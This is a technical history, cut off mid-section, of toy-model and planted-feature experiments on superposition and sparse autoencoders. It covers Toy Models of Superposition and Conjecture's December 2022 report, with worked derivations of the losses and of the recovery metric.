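# The synthetic-data experiments behind sparse autoencoder interpretability, 2022 to 2023

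## Features, superposition and sparse dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, hoping to split that activity into parts a person can understand. It is a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a trained network does by examining its inner workings. Researchers began to use the method widely on language models in 2023. Both before and during that work, they tested it on artificial data built from parts they had chosen, so they could check whether the method recovered those parts.

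### Neurons and features

A neural network processes its input in layers. For each input, a layer produces a list of numbers, one per neuron, called its activation vector. The activation vector of a layer with 512 neurons can be pictured as an arrow in a 512-dimensional space, called activation space.

Many neurons in neural networks are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) gives the example of a neuron in the image network Inception v1 that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. A neuron in the paper's own small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. When a neuron like this is active, it is hard to tell what the network has detected. Other neurons are easier to interpret because they respond to nearly one thing, such as those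 in the early layers of image networks that detect curves and little else.

A "feature" is, roughly, what a neuron should ideally represent, but the term is hard to define. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, considered three definitions. If any function of the input counts as a feature, then "cat plus car" is one, which seems wrong. If only properties that people understand count, the definition excludes any property that a protein-folding network represents but chemists have not discovered. Elhage and colleagues settled, loosely, on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admitted that this is slightly circular. The experiments on synthetic data use a simpler definition, in which a feature is a property of the input that the network represents. The working assumption is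 that the network represents each feature as a direction in activation space.

The assumption that features are directions draws partly on earlier work with word embeddings, the vectors that language software assigns to words. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen", as if gender were a direction one could add and subtract. The way networks compute also supports the assumption. They mostly multiply and add, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a direction in one step, whereas a feature stored in a more complicated format would take several. Detecting a feature can still require arbitrarily complicated computation. The assumption requires only that the activation vector be the sum of the active features' directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is active.

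### More features than dimensions

A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions. A network that represents more than d features in that space must represent some of them with directions that are not perpendicular, which is called superposition. Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, because when there are more features than neurons, not every feature can have its own neuron.

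How can this work without hopeless confusion? Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, use an example with colours. Put red, green and blue in a plane, as three arrows of length 1 at 120 degrees to each other:

red = (1, 0), green = (−1/2, √3/2), blue = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The three arrows add up to zero, so different colours can land on the same point. A dark red (one third red, nothing else) and a salmon (full red, two thirds green, two thirds blue) both land on (1/3, 0). If at most two of the three primaries are ever present, and never in negative amounts, then each point in the plane corresponds to exactly one mixture, and (1/3, 0) is dark red. Three features can therefore fit in two dimensions if they are never all active together, but a colour that needs all three, such as salmon, can't be represented.

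The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension d, so a high-dimensional space can hold many features that overlap only a little. Interference limits how many can be active at once, because each active feature adds a faint signal along the direction of every other feature, and these signals accumulate. The LessWrong post *some costs of superposition* gives a rough estimate: with n features in d dimensions, the signal stays above the noise as long as fewer than about d/(8 ln n) features are active at once. For 4,096 features in 512 dimensions, that allows seven. Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved similar results for features that are either on or off. If features switch on at random and their directions are well spread, a single linear readout followed by a threshold identifies the active ones, with high probability, up to a number of order d/log n. If the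 readout must work for every possible combination of active features, the guarantee falls to order √d.

Researchers now disagree about how much superposition accounts for real neurons that seem to mix unrelated concepts. In October 2026 Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that the field had misread its best-known evidence. Cammarata, who was among the first to study the neurons of Inception v1, now blames that network's architecture. In later designs of the same size, trained on the same data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons in language models add to the output, whereas earlier work had mostly looked at what activates them. One neuron is active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking tool John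 the Ripper and one about the Gospels, but it contributes the word "John" both times. They found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), which covers 23 open models, replies that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons on each token (a word or piece of a word) but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. Some parts of a language model also have no neurons. The residual stream, the running vector to which each layer of a transformer adds its output, has no axes with special status, so anyone who wants to find features there must look for directions.

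### The dictionary learning problem

Suppose, then, that activation vectors really are sums of a few features. In symbols,

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₙfₙ

where x is an activation vector with d entries, the fᵢ are the feature directions, there are more of them than dimensions, and the amounts aᵢ are never negative and mostly zero. Someone studying the network sees only the x's. Dictionary learning is the problem of working out both the directions and the amounts from a large collection of x's, and the set of directions is the dictionary. With the directions already in hand, the problem reduces to compressed sensing, which is hard enough: finding the sparsest answer exactly is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case.

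The formulation comes from neuroscience. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field set out to explain why certain cells in the visual cortex respond to small edges at particular angles. They treated an image patch as a weighted sum of basis functions, with coefficients that could be negative, unlike the aᵢ above. They then searched for the functions that minimised the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on activity spread over many coefficients. One of the penalties they tried was the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, now known as the L1 penalty. When trained on patches from ten photographs of the American northwest, most of the 192 functions became small oriented edges, like those the cells respond to.

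They also tested the algorithm on artificial images made from sparse pixels, gratings, or small overlapping striped patches. Each time, the learned functions matched the components. Tests on data with known components are therefore as old as the method. A follow-up paper, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997), concentrated on the case that matters for superposition, where there are more functions than dimensions.

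Two later projects applied the idea to language. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, claimed that the vector for an ambiguous word such as "tie" is a weighted sum of vectors for its senses (clothing, a drawn match and so on). To test this, they merged random pairs of words in Wikipedia into single artificial words, trained new vectors, and compared each with the sum their theory predicted. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was about 0.9 with ten merged pairs and still above 0.7 with 30,000 pairs, some 90% of the vocabulary. They then ran a standard dictionary learning algorithm, k-SVD, on 300-dimensional word vectors, representing each word with at most five of about 2,000 directions. The directions for "tie" were near words like "trousers", "scoreline" and "wires", though the last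 one or two of a word's five directions were often mistakes. Most coefficients were positive, although the algorithm did not require this.

Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, did require it. They learned one dictionary for all the layers of BERT, a 12-layer language model. One of their directions was active in the lowest layer for the word "left" in any sense, but by layer 4 it was active only for "left" as in "departed". Using that direction's coefficient alone to distinguish the verb from other uses gave an F1 score of 96.5, compared with 96.3 for a BERT model fine-tuned to label parts of speech. They could check this because people had already labelled the verbs in a corpus.

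### The sparse autoencoder

All these algorithms are slow for the same reason: for each vector they have to search for the right coefficients. A sparse autoencoder replaces the search with one cheap step. Its encoder multiplies the activation vector by a matrix W, adds a bias b, and applies a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Its decoder D rebuilds the vector from the result:

c = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Dc

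Each entry of c is the activation of one latent, and the matching column of D is that latent's direction. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the second is the L1 penalty on the m latents, and λ sets the balance between them. The columns of D normally have length 1. Without this constraint, training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, for example by doubling a column and halving its latent's activation.

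Bricken and colleagues chose sparse autoencoders over the classic algorithms partly for speed, since they wanted to train on 8 billion activation vectors. Their other reason was that a powerful solver might recover features that the network itself cannot read. A sparse autoencoder is built much like a layer of the network, so its ability to recover features should be about the same as the network's.

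Why should a penalty on total activation lead to the true directions? The three arrows at 120 degrees show it. Let one feature be active at a time, with strength 1, so that the data consist of just three points. A dictionary that contains the true directions rebuilds red with a single latent at activation 1, and the L1 cost is 1. Now rotate the whole dictionary by 60 degrees. Red lies midway between two of the new directions, at plus and minus 60 degrees, and since

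(1/2, √3/2) + (1/2, −√3/2) = (1, 0)

those two latents at activation 1 each rebuild it perfectly. The same holds for green and blue. The reconstruction error is zero for both dictionaries and cannot tell them apart. The L1 cost can, because it is now 2.

The same holds at angles other than 60 degrees. Non-negative amounts of unit arrows that add up to an arrow of length 1 must total at least 1, and they total exactly 1 only if every arrow in use points the same way as the target. The advantage of the true directions shrinks as the alternatives get closer to them. Representing red with two directions 10 degrees to either side of it takes a total of about 1.015. The advantage also depends on features being active separately. If red and green always occurred together, their sum would be an arrow of length 1, and one latent for the pair would give a smaller total than a latent for each.

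The example also shows a limitation of the simple encoder. If the rows of W are the three true directions and b is zero, the encoder computes 1, −1/2 and −1/2 for red alone, and the ReLU leaves 1, 0, 0, which is correct. For red and green together at full strength, it returns 1/2, 1/2, 0, which are the correct features at half their size. No other choice of weights for three latents gets every such case exactly right, but a solver that minimized the L1 penalty would.

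### Tests with an answer key

Anyone can see which dictionary is correct for three arrows in a plane, but nobody can for a language model, because there is no list or count of its features and no guarantee that it has features in the required sense. A low reconstruction error does not prove that a dictionary is correct, as the rotated triangle shows. A latent that looks meaningful to a person is only weak evidence, because a direction can be meaningful and still be a blend of two that the network keeps separate. Arora and colleagues could at least compare their word senses with WordNet, a dictionary that people had compiled, but nobody has compiled one for the hidden layers of a transformer.

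Researchers therefore turned to artificial data, which they used in two different ways. In September 2022, Elhage and colleagues generated lists of sparse feature values and trained a small network to compress each list into fewer dimensions and then recover it. They chose the feature values but not the directions that represented the features, which the network learned and which they read from its weights. This kind of experiment can show whether and when training produces superposition.

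The other way is to plant the directions. The experimenter draws a set of them, adds up a few chosen at random in random amounts for each data point, and gives the method only the sums. No network takes part in making the data, so the experiment tests whether a method can undo superposition that is already there, not whether networks use it. *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, published by the AI safety company Conjecture in December 2022, planted features this way and recovered them with a sparse autoencoder. Planting allows the stricter check because every learned direction can be compared with the planted ones. But the experimenter has to decide how the directions are spread, how many are active at once and which of them occur together, and a trained network may have arranged all three differently.

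## September 2022: small networks that store more features than dimensions

Before 2022, superposition was a conjecture that, as far as Elhage and colleagues knew, no one had unambiguously demonstrated in any network. So they looked for it in very small networks trained on synthetic features.

### The data and the model

The setup starts from an imaginary large network in which every feature has its own neuron. Each input x lists the activations of that network's n neurons on one example. The small network has to compress these n numbers into m numbers, where m is less than n, and then rebuild the original list.

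Elhage and colleagues gave the data the properties they thought real features have. Most features are absent from most inputs. For example, few places in an image contain a dog's head, and few words refer to Martin Luther King. So each xᵢ is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and is otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a distribution they called arbitrary. The features are independent, except in the experiments on correlation. Some features also matter more to a task than others, so each has an importance Iᵢ, which weights its error in the training loss.

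The network computes

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The i-th column of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction in which the network stores feature i. The hidden vector h is therefore a sum of columns, each scaled by the strength of its feature. To rebuild the input, the network takes the dot product of h with every column, adds a bias and applies the ReLU. Training reduces the squared error, weighted by importance and summed over features and inputs:

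L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

As a control, they trained the same network without the ReLU. Any difference between the two must come from that one step.

The length of each column of W shows whether the network has stored the corresponding feature (near 1) or dropped it (near 0). If the columns for two stored features are not perpendicular, their directions overlap.

### Twenty features in five dimensions

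The first experiment had 20 features and 5 hidden dimensions, and each feature was 70% as important as the one before. The linear network stored the five most important features at right angles to each other and dropped the other fifteen, regardless of sparsity. Principal component analysis (PCA), the standard linear method of compressing data, would do much the same.

The network with the ReLU also stored only five features when every feature was always active. As the features became sparser, it stored more. The less important features were the first to share dimensions, in antipodal pairs (two features stored in exactly opposite directions). The most important features had their own dimensions for longer, but at high sparsity they shared too. A run with 80 features in 20 dimensions showed a similar pattern.

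A smaller version, with five features in two dimensions, can be drawn on paper. When the features are dense, the network stores two of them at right angles. At 80% sparsity, it stores four as two antipodal pairs that form a cross, and drops the least important feature. At 90% sparsity, it stores all five as a pentagon.

### Feature benefit against interference

Why does a ReLU at the output change what the network stores? For the linear network, Elhage and colleagues adapted an earlier result by Saxe and colleagues and wrote the loss, roughly, as two sums:

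Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

The first sum gets smaller as more columns reach length 1, a gain that "Toy Models of Superposition" calls feature benefit. The second sum is interference, which grows whenever two stored directions are not perpendicular. In a linear network, storing more than m features never reduces the loss, because the added interference is always at least as large as the added feature benefit.

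For the ReLU network, they grouped the inputs by the number of active features. When features are very sparse, nearly all inputs have none or one. If the one active feature is at full strength, the loss becomes

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σ_{i≠j} Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

With the ReLU, only positive interference matters. Two directions more than 90 degrees apart have a negative dot product, so the interference between them is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero. The three colour arrows at 120 degrees interfere only in this harmless way. In a pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, and a feature active at strength 1 adds about 0.31 to each neighbour's output. A slightly negative bias removes some of that, and the network learns slightly longer columns to compensate. The proofs by Ivanitskiy and colleagues use the same formula for reading out features, and the bias that works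 there is also a small negative number, about the same for every feature.

None of this helps much when several features are active together. Their interference adds up, and some of it affects features that are present, where the ReLU cannot simply remove it. Superposition is useful only if features are rarely active together.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case shows how large the gain can be. The calculation below is not from the paper, whose exact losses are in a notebook. It uses two independent, equally important features, each active with probability p = 1 − S, and a single hidden number h.

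One option is to drop the second feature, with W = (1, 0). The first comes back exactly. For the second, the best available guess is its mean, p/2, which the bias can supply. The expected squared error is then the variance of x₂:

E[x₂²] − (E[x₂])² = p/3 − p²/4

The other option is to store both in opposite directions, with W = (1, −1) and zero bias. Then h = x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only one feature is active, both outputs are exactly right. If both are active, they partly cancel. With x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.3, for example, h is 0.5 and the outputs are 0.5 and 0, so each is wrong by 0.3, the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 1/6. There are two such errors, and they occur with probability p², so the expected cost is

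p² × 2 × 1/6 = p²/3

At p = 0.1, dropping a feature gives a loss of about 0.031, and storing both gives a loss of about 0.003. The losses are equal when p/3 − p²/4 = p²/3, which gives p = 4/7. Below that, superposition has the lower loss.

This is because a dropped feature causes an error whenever it is active, while an antipodal pair causes one only when both features are active. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, derived the same trade-off for any distribution of feature strengths. They concluded that the best arrangement always uses superposition if independent features are rarely active.

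Storing two features in opposite directions doesn't help the linear control. Without the ReLU, each feature adds its negative to the other's output. Even with the best scale and bias, the loss is p/3 − p²/4, the same as from dropping one feature.

Sharing is less beneficial when the two features differ in importance. If errors on the second feature count I times as much as errors on the first, dropping the second gives a loss of I(p/3 − p²/4), while sharing gives a loss of (1 + I)p²/6. For I = 0.1, sharing gives the lower loss only when p is below 0.16.

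### Phase changes

Elhage and colleagues also trained networks on the two-feature problem. They varied the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 and the probability that a feature is active from 1 to 0.01. At each setting they trained ten networks, discarded the worst and averaged the rest. The resulting map has three regions. In one the network stores only the first feature, in another it stores both in opposite directions along its one dimension, and in the third it stores only the second. The boundaries looked sharp, and they agreed with a map computed from the exact losses of the three arrangements. Three features in two dimensions gave a similar picture.

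"Toy Models of Superposition" called these boundaries phase changes, using the term loosely for any discontinuous change. They appear in the computed map because each arrangement has a smooth loss curve, and the best arrangement changes abruptly where two curves cross, as at p = 4/7 above.

A trained network can also use weights that belong to none of the three arrangements. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind worked out the loss for all possible weights in a network without biases. He found another solution for features that are both important and often active, in which both weights are near 1/√2 and each output is the average of the two features. Its loss is p/3 − p²/4, which equals the loss from dropping a feature when the network has a bias and is lower than that loss when it has none. McGrath also found that some solutions change gradually into one another,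 which explained a blurred area in the map. Two particular arrangements therefore have equal loss at 4/7, but the boundary for trained networks need not lie exactly there.

Researchers at Redwood Research, who had reproduced these experiments, offered an explanation of the three outcomes in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan et al., 2022). They treated dimensions as a limited resource that the network divides among features, and called each feature's share, between 0 and 1, its capacity. At the lowest loss the network can reach with its dimensions, giving a little more capacity to any feature with a partial share would reduce the loss by the same amount. A feature gets a full dimension if extra capacity would reduce the loss by more than that amount, however much the feature already has, and none if it would always reduce the loss by less. Partial shares arise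 only when each addition of capacity helps less than the last. In their toy model, which has quadratic activations, this holds for sparse features, while dense features each get either a full dimension or none.

### Geometric arrangements

Elhage and colleagues gave the network 30 dimensions and 400 features that were equally important and equally sparse. They then divided the number of dimensions by the approximate number of features the network stored. This ratio fell as the features became sparser, but it levelled off at 1 and again at 1/2, where the features were in antipodal pairs, two to a dimension.

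They also defined a dimensionality for each feature separately:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1 and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1. In a triangle, each of the other two directions has a dot product of −1/2 with the first, so the score is 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. The 400 features clustered at a few such fractions. Elhage and colleagues matched them to shapes:

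| Dimensionality | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| 3/4 | tetrahedron (4 features in 3 dimensions) |
| 2/3 | triangle (3 in 2) |
| 1/2 | antipodal pair (2 in 1) |
| 2/5 | pentagon (5 in 2) |
| 3/8 | square antiprism (8 in 3) |

Several of these shapes solve the Thomson problem of how mutually repelling charges settle on a sphere. This makes sense because stored features of equal length are points on a sphere, and interference penalises points that are close together. Small shapes also sat in perpendicular subspaces, so features in one shape did not interfere with features in another. During training, the loss dropped suddenly when features jumped from one fraction to another.

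When features were unequal, their geometric arrangement deformed before a different one replaced it. Elhage and colleagues started with five features arranged as a pentagon in two dimensions, each active 5% of the time, and changed the frequency of one. The other features moved away from it as it became more frequent and closer as it became rarer. When it was about two and a half times rarer than the rest, the best arrangement was two antipodal pairs made up of the other four features, with the rare feature left unrepresented.

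They suspected that all this was "too elegant to be true" of networks in general, and later work on the same toy model supports that suspicion. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note from Anthropic, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) again found the angles of a pentagon when features were active 25% of the time. At 0.1%, they found no clean geometry, though there appeared to be an upper limit on how strongly any two features interfered.

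Guo and colleagues trained the model with 10,000 equally important features. Narrow networks stored some features and dropped the rest, even though nothing distinguished one feature from another. Wider networks stored more, until they stored all of them. For n features, of which E are active on average, the width needed to store them all rises roughly as E log(n/E). Elhage and colleagues had already borrowed a bound of this form from compressed sensing. It implies that if each feature's chance of being active stays fixed, the number of features that fit grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions, though each dimension can hold more features when they are active less often.

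### Correlated features

Independent features are convenient but unrealistic, since fur, ears and eyes tend to appear in the same pictures. Elhage and colleagues therefore made some sets of features that were always active or inactive together, with independent strengths, and others in which only one feature could be active at a time.

Features that occurred together ended up perpendicular when there was room. Two such pairs in two dimensions formed a cross, with the members of each pair at right angles. In a larger run, with two sets of ten features in ten dimensions, the features within each set were nearly perpendicular, and all the overlap was between the sets. Features that never occurred together took opposite directions, where interference does no harm.

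Three correlated pairs could not all be at right angles in two dimensions, so the six features formed a hexagon with the members of each pair side by side. This held while features were active up to about 5% of the time. Between 5% and 15%, one pair merged into a single direction. By about 25%, all three pairs had merged, and above 50% the solution was essentially that of PCA. When a pair merges, the network stores the sum of the two features and discards their difference, so no later method can tell them apart from the hidden vector alone.

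Real text has richer correlations than this. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues trained the same kind of network to compress records of which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage of Wikipedia. Under tight compression, related words formed clusters, and the months formed a circle. Overlap between words that occur together is partly useful because, for example, "December" helps to reconstruct "Christmas". On this evidence, the 2022 account of interference as noise to avoid or filter out is incomplete for realistic data.

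### Computing with shared neurons

The hidden layer in these experiments only stores features and has no activation function. Any rotation of W gives an equally good network, so no individual hidden unit has a special meaning. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues first put a ReLU in the hidden layer as well. With 10 features and 5 neurons, each neuron represented one feature when the features were dense and several when they were sparse. But the hidden ReLU did not help with this task, and the trained network bypassed it wherever possible.

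In the next experiments, networks were trained to output the absolute value of each input, a task that requires the ReLU. Nonzero inputs lay between −1 and 1. A network can do this exactly with two neurons per feature, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and a network with 3 features and 6 neurons learned this solution. The main experiment had 100 features but only 40 neurons, enough to compute 20 features exactly by this method. Each feature was 80% as important as the one before.

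When features were active 30% of the time or more, every neuron represented a single feature. At 10%, a few neurons began to mix features slightly. At 1%, neurons for important features still represented mostly one feature each, while others in the same layer represented many unimportant ones. At 0.1%, all 40 neurons were highly polysemantic. Many of the mixed neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others, so they would appear to have a single meaning if judged by their strongest activations. Researchers studying neurons in language models had reported the same pattern.

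"Toy Models of Superposition" describes how two features can share a neuron in one of these networks. Suppose a neuron has input weights 2 and −1/2 for features A and B, and output weights 1/2 and 2. If A is 1, the neuron's activation is 2, which contributes the correct value of 1 to A's output but a false 4 to B's. If B is −1, the activation is 1/2, which contributes the correct 1 to B's output and a false 1/4 to A's. With weights of equal magnitude, both false signals would be 1. The uneven weights concentrate the error on B, and a second neuron cancels it by strongly inhibiting B's output when A is active. If this makes B's output negative, the output ReLU sets it to zero.

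This experiment showed that training can produce useful computation on overlapping features, for one simple function. It could not show how much the network gained, because changing the sparsity also changes the task, so losses at different sparsities are not comparable. There are still few trained examples of computation in superposition. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of 100 sparse inputs. When they replaced squared error with fourth-power error, which penalizes large errors more heavily, the network appeared to compute all 100.

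### What might carry over to real networks

Elhage and colleagues expected real networks to show superposition and a mixture of single-meaning and polysemantic neurons, as their toy models did. They were much less certain that the geometric shapes and the jumps during training would also appear in real networks.

"Toy Models of Superposition" offers as evidence that larger networks also store more features than dimensions the fit between its toy model and earlier observations of those networks. In Inception v1, later layers detect rarer things and have more polysemantic neurons, as the toy model predicts. This is weak evidence, since polysemantic neurons can have other causes, and Cammarata has since blamed the architecture for those in Inception v1. The basic findings about the toy model are better supported. Besides the groups at Redwood and DeepMind, Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing at OpenAI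 reproduced a number of them with their own code.

They also thought that the link between superposition and adversarial examples, small changes to an input that cause large errors, might carry over to real networks. Under superposition, each output responds slightly to many other features, so an attacker can cause a large error by making small changes to many of them at once. In the toy model, vulnerability to these attacks more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) used the toy model with 100 features in 20 dimensions to show that superposition and robustness affect each other.

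*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) compared the toy model with language models more directly. In its version of the toy model, when all features share the space, the loss falls in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions for a wide range of feature frequencies. This happens because the squared overlap between two directions in a crowded space of m dimensions is typically about 1/m. Four families of open language models matched these predictions. Some crowding is unavoidable in such models because they must represent more than fifty thousand tokens in at most a few thousand dimensions. The match is good evidence that real networks are in the crowded regime, but it does not show what their features are.

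Elhage and colleagues assumed an unlimited supply of training data, which proved important. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, trained the same model on fixed datasets, with 10,000 features and as few as two dimensions. On small datasets, the network memorised the training examples, whose representations formed a polygon, while the feature directions had no clear pattern. With enough data, it instead stored five features, arranged in a pentagon. Adam Jermyn, who replicated the work, found that in two dimensions this change happened once each feature had appeared about ten times. In that setting, it makes sense to look for a network's features only if they appeared often enough in training for the network to learn them.

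### Three routes out of superposition

*Toy Models of Superposition* studies superposition mainly because of its implications for safety. To show that a network has no mechanism for deceiving its users, for example, one would want a complete list of its features, which superposition makes hard to obtain. The paper calls any method that could produce such a list a solution to superposition, and describes three approaches.

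The first approach that "Toy Models of Superposition" discusses is to train networks without superposition. In the toy networks, an L1 penalty on the hidden activations easily removes it but raises the loss. Elhage and colleagues expected that removing it from a real network would hurt performance substantially, because superposition in effect gives the network many more neurons. They wondered whether mixture-of-experts models, which run only a few blocks of neurons on each input, could have enough neurons to do without it. Bricken and colleagues reported in 2023 that this approach had failed for them.

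The second route leaves the network alone and searches for the feature directions afterwards. Elhage and colleagues called this a "relatively standard" sparse coding problem, since features that are directions, with few active at once, lead straight to dictionary learning. In matrix form, one stacks d activation vectors of length m into a matrix H and looks for a matrix A of size d × n, mostly zeros, and a matrix B of size n × m such that

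H ≈ AB

The rows of B are the directions, and each row of A lists the amounts for one activation vector.

The scale was unusual. For a large language model, H might have millions of columns, one per neuron, and billions of rows, one per token. The dictionary might need a thousand times as many directions as neurons, or more, and nobody would know the right number in advance. Training would also have already fixed the amount of superposition, whereas on the first route interference pushes the network towards having less.

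The third route combines the other two by reducing superposition somewhat during training and then decoding what remains. "Toy Models of Superposition" argued that a small reduction should barely increase the loss, because a trained network already has the amount of superposition that minimises its loss, and the loss is almost flat near a minimum.

They believed that any of the three would work on their toy networks, but they did not test the second. The paper reports no experiment that runs a sparse autoencoder, or any other dictionary learning method, on a toy network's hidden vectors and compares the result with the columns of W. They already had everything they needed for such a test. Even a perfect method could have recovered only what the network had stored, so it would have missed the features the network had dropped and found a single direction for each merged pair.

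## December 2022: a sparse autoencoder recovers planted features

In mid-December 2022, three months after *Toy Models of Superposition*, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge published Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, which tested a sparse autoencoder on data with planted features. They released the report unfinished and without code so that others could start on the problem sooner. Half of it covers artificial data, on which the method worked well, and the other half covers a small language model, where the results were hard to interpret.

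### The planted data

The data had 256 dimensions and 512 planted features. The team drew each feature's direction at random from the unit sphere. Random directions in a space this large are close to perpendicular. The cosine between two of them is typically about 1/√256, or 0.06, and roughly three quarters of pairs lie within 4 degrees of a right angle.

Each data point x was a sum of a few of these directions. For each feature, one random draw determined whether it was active, and another, uniform between 0 and 1, gave its strength. On average, five of the 512 features were active, and about 98% of data points would have had between one and ten.

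Suppose five features are active and we test for an absent sixth by taking the dot product of x with its direction. The result should be zero, but by a rough calculation, interference from the active features typically throws it off by about 0.08. The largest error across all the absent features is usually around 0.25, so a feature present at strength 0.6 stands out clearly, but one at 0.1 does not. The earlier estimate of how many features can be active at once, d/(8 ln n), comes to 5.1 for these data. The test was therefore not trivially easy, even with only two features per dimension.

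### Frequencies and correlations

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge wanted data that resembled real activations, with some features more frequent than others and some that tended to occur together. (A researcher at Anthropic, whose team was testing similar autoencoders, commented that their own synthetic data had neither property.)

They began by drawing 512 numbers, one per feature, from a multivariate normal distribution with a random covariance matrix, so some pairs of numbers tended to be high or low together. They replaced each number with its cumulative probability under the standard normal distribution, a value between 0 and 1. Next they made these values decay exponentially with the feature's index, so that earlier features were more common than later ones. Finally they multiplied all the values by one factor, chosen so that five features would be active on average. They used the results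 as the probabilities in 512 separate coin tosses, which determined whether each feature was active.

This procedure correlates the probabilities but hardly correlates the features. In reply to a reader's question, Sharkey confirmed that once the probabilities are known, the presence of one feature gives no information about another (*All of Lee Sharkey's Comments + Replies*).

How much correlation remains depends on how often the team sampled from the normal distribution, which Conjecture's description leaves unclear. It mentions only "a single sample", and outsiders could not check the code because it was proprietary, according to *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* (2023). If one sample fixed the probabilities for the whole dataset, the features were exactly independent. If the team drew a new sample for every data point, the features could have a small correlation,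 up to a fixed limit.

To find the limit, let s₁ and s₂ be 1 when features 1 and 2 are active and 0 otherwise. Let each probability be a uniform random variable multiplied by a constant, with mean q. It then ranges from 0 to 2q. The coin tosses are separate, so the features can vary together only as far as their probabilities do:

cov(s₁, s₂) = cov(p₁, p₂) ≤ (2q)²/12 = q²/3

The variance of s₁ is q(1 − q), so

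corr(s₁, s₂) ≤ (q²/3) / (q(1 − q)) = q / (3(1 − q))

With five features out of 512 active, q is about 0.01 and the limit is about 0.003. Even if the probabilities of two features rose and fell together perfectly, seeing one feature active would raise the chance of the other only from 1% to 1.33%. The limit is higher for the most common features, at 0.018 for a pair that are each active 5% of the time. Most pairs in a random covariance matrix will be far below either limit.

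The planted features were therefore effectively independent, though their frequencies varied. Despite what the description of the data suggests, the experiment provides almost no evidence about features that occur together.

### The autoencoder and its loss

The autoencoder has the form described earlier, with separate encoder and decoder matrices, W and D, so a latent can detect one direction and write a different one. Unless stated otherwise, there were 512 latents, matching the number of planted features. The team trained the autoencoder with the Adam optimiser at a learning rate of 0.001, on batches of 256 data points.

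For data of dimension d and a dictionary of m latents, the loss was

L = (1/d)‖x − Dc‖² + (α/m)(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₘ)

The divisions by d and m matter when comparing this experiment with others. Multiplying the whole loss by d doesn't change the best solution and gives the simpler form used earlier, with λ = αd/m. For 256 dimensions and 512 latents, λ is half of α. Dividing by m also weakens the penalty on each latent as the dictionary grows, and Sharkey later regretted this choice.

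The loss does not refer to the planted directions, so the experiment tested whether minimising it would still produce the right dictionary.

### Measuring recovery

A perfect dictionary may list the features in any order, so the learned matrix cannot simply be subtracted from the true one. The team used the mean max cosine similarity (MMCS). For n planted features fᵢ and learned directions dⱼ, it is

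MMCS = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(fᵢ, dⱼ)

The score is the average cosine similarity between each planted feature and the learned direction closest to it. A score of 1 means that the dictionary contains every planted direction exactly.

The three colour arrows at 120 degrees make a small example. In the dictionary rotated by 60 degrees, the nearest learned direction to each colour is 60 degrees away. Every maximum is cos 60° = 0.5, so the MMCS is 0.5, even though this dictionary rebuilds the data without error. Now take a second dictionary that contains red and green exactly, but whose third direction is a near copy of green, at 130 degrees. Blue lies at 240 degrees. Its closest match is the near copy, 110 degrees away, with a cosine of −0.34, and the score is

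(1 + 1 − 0.34)/3 ≈ 0.55

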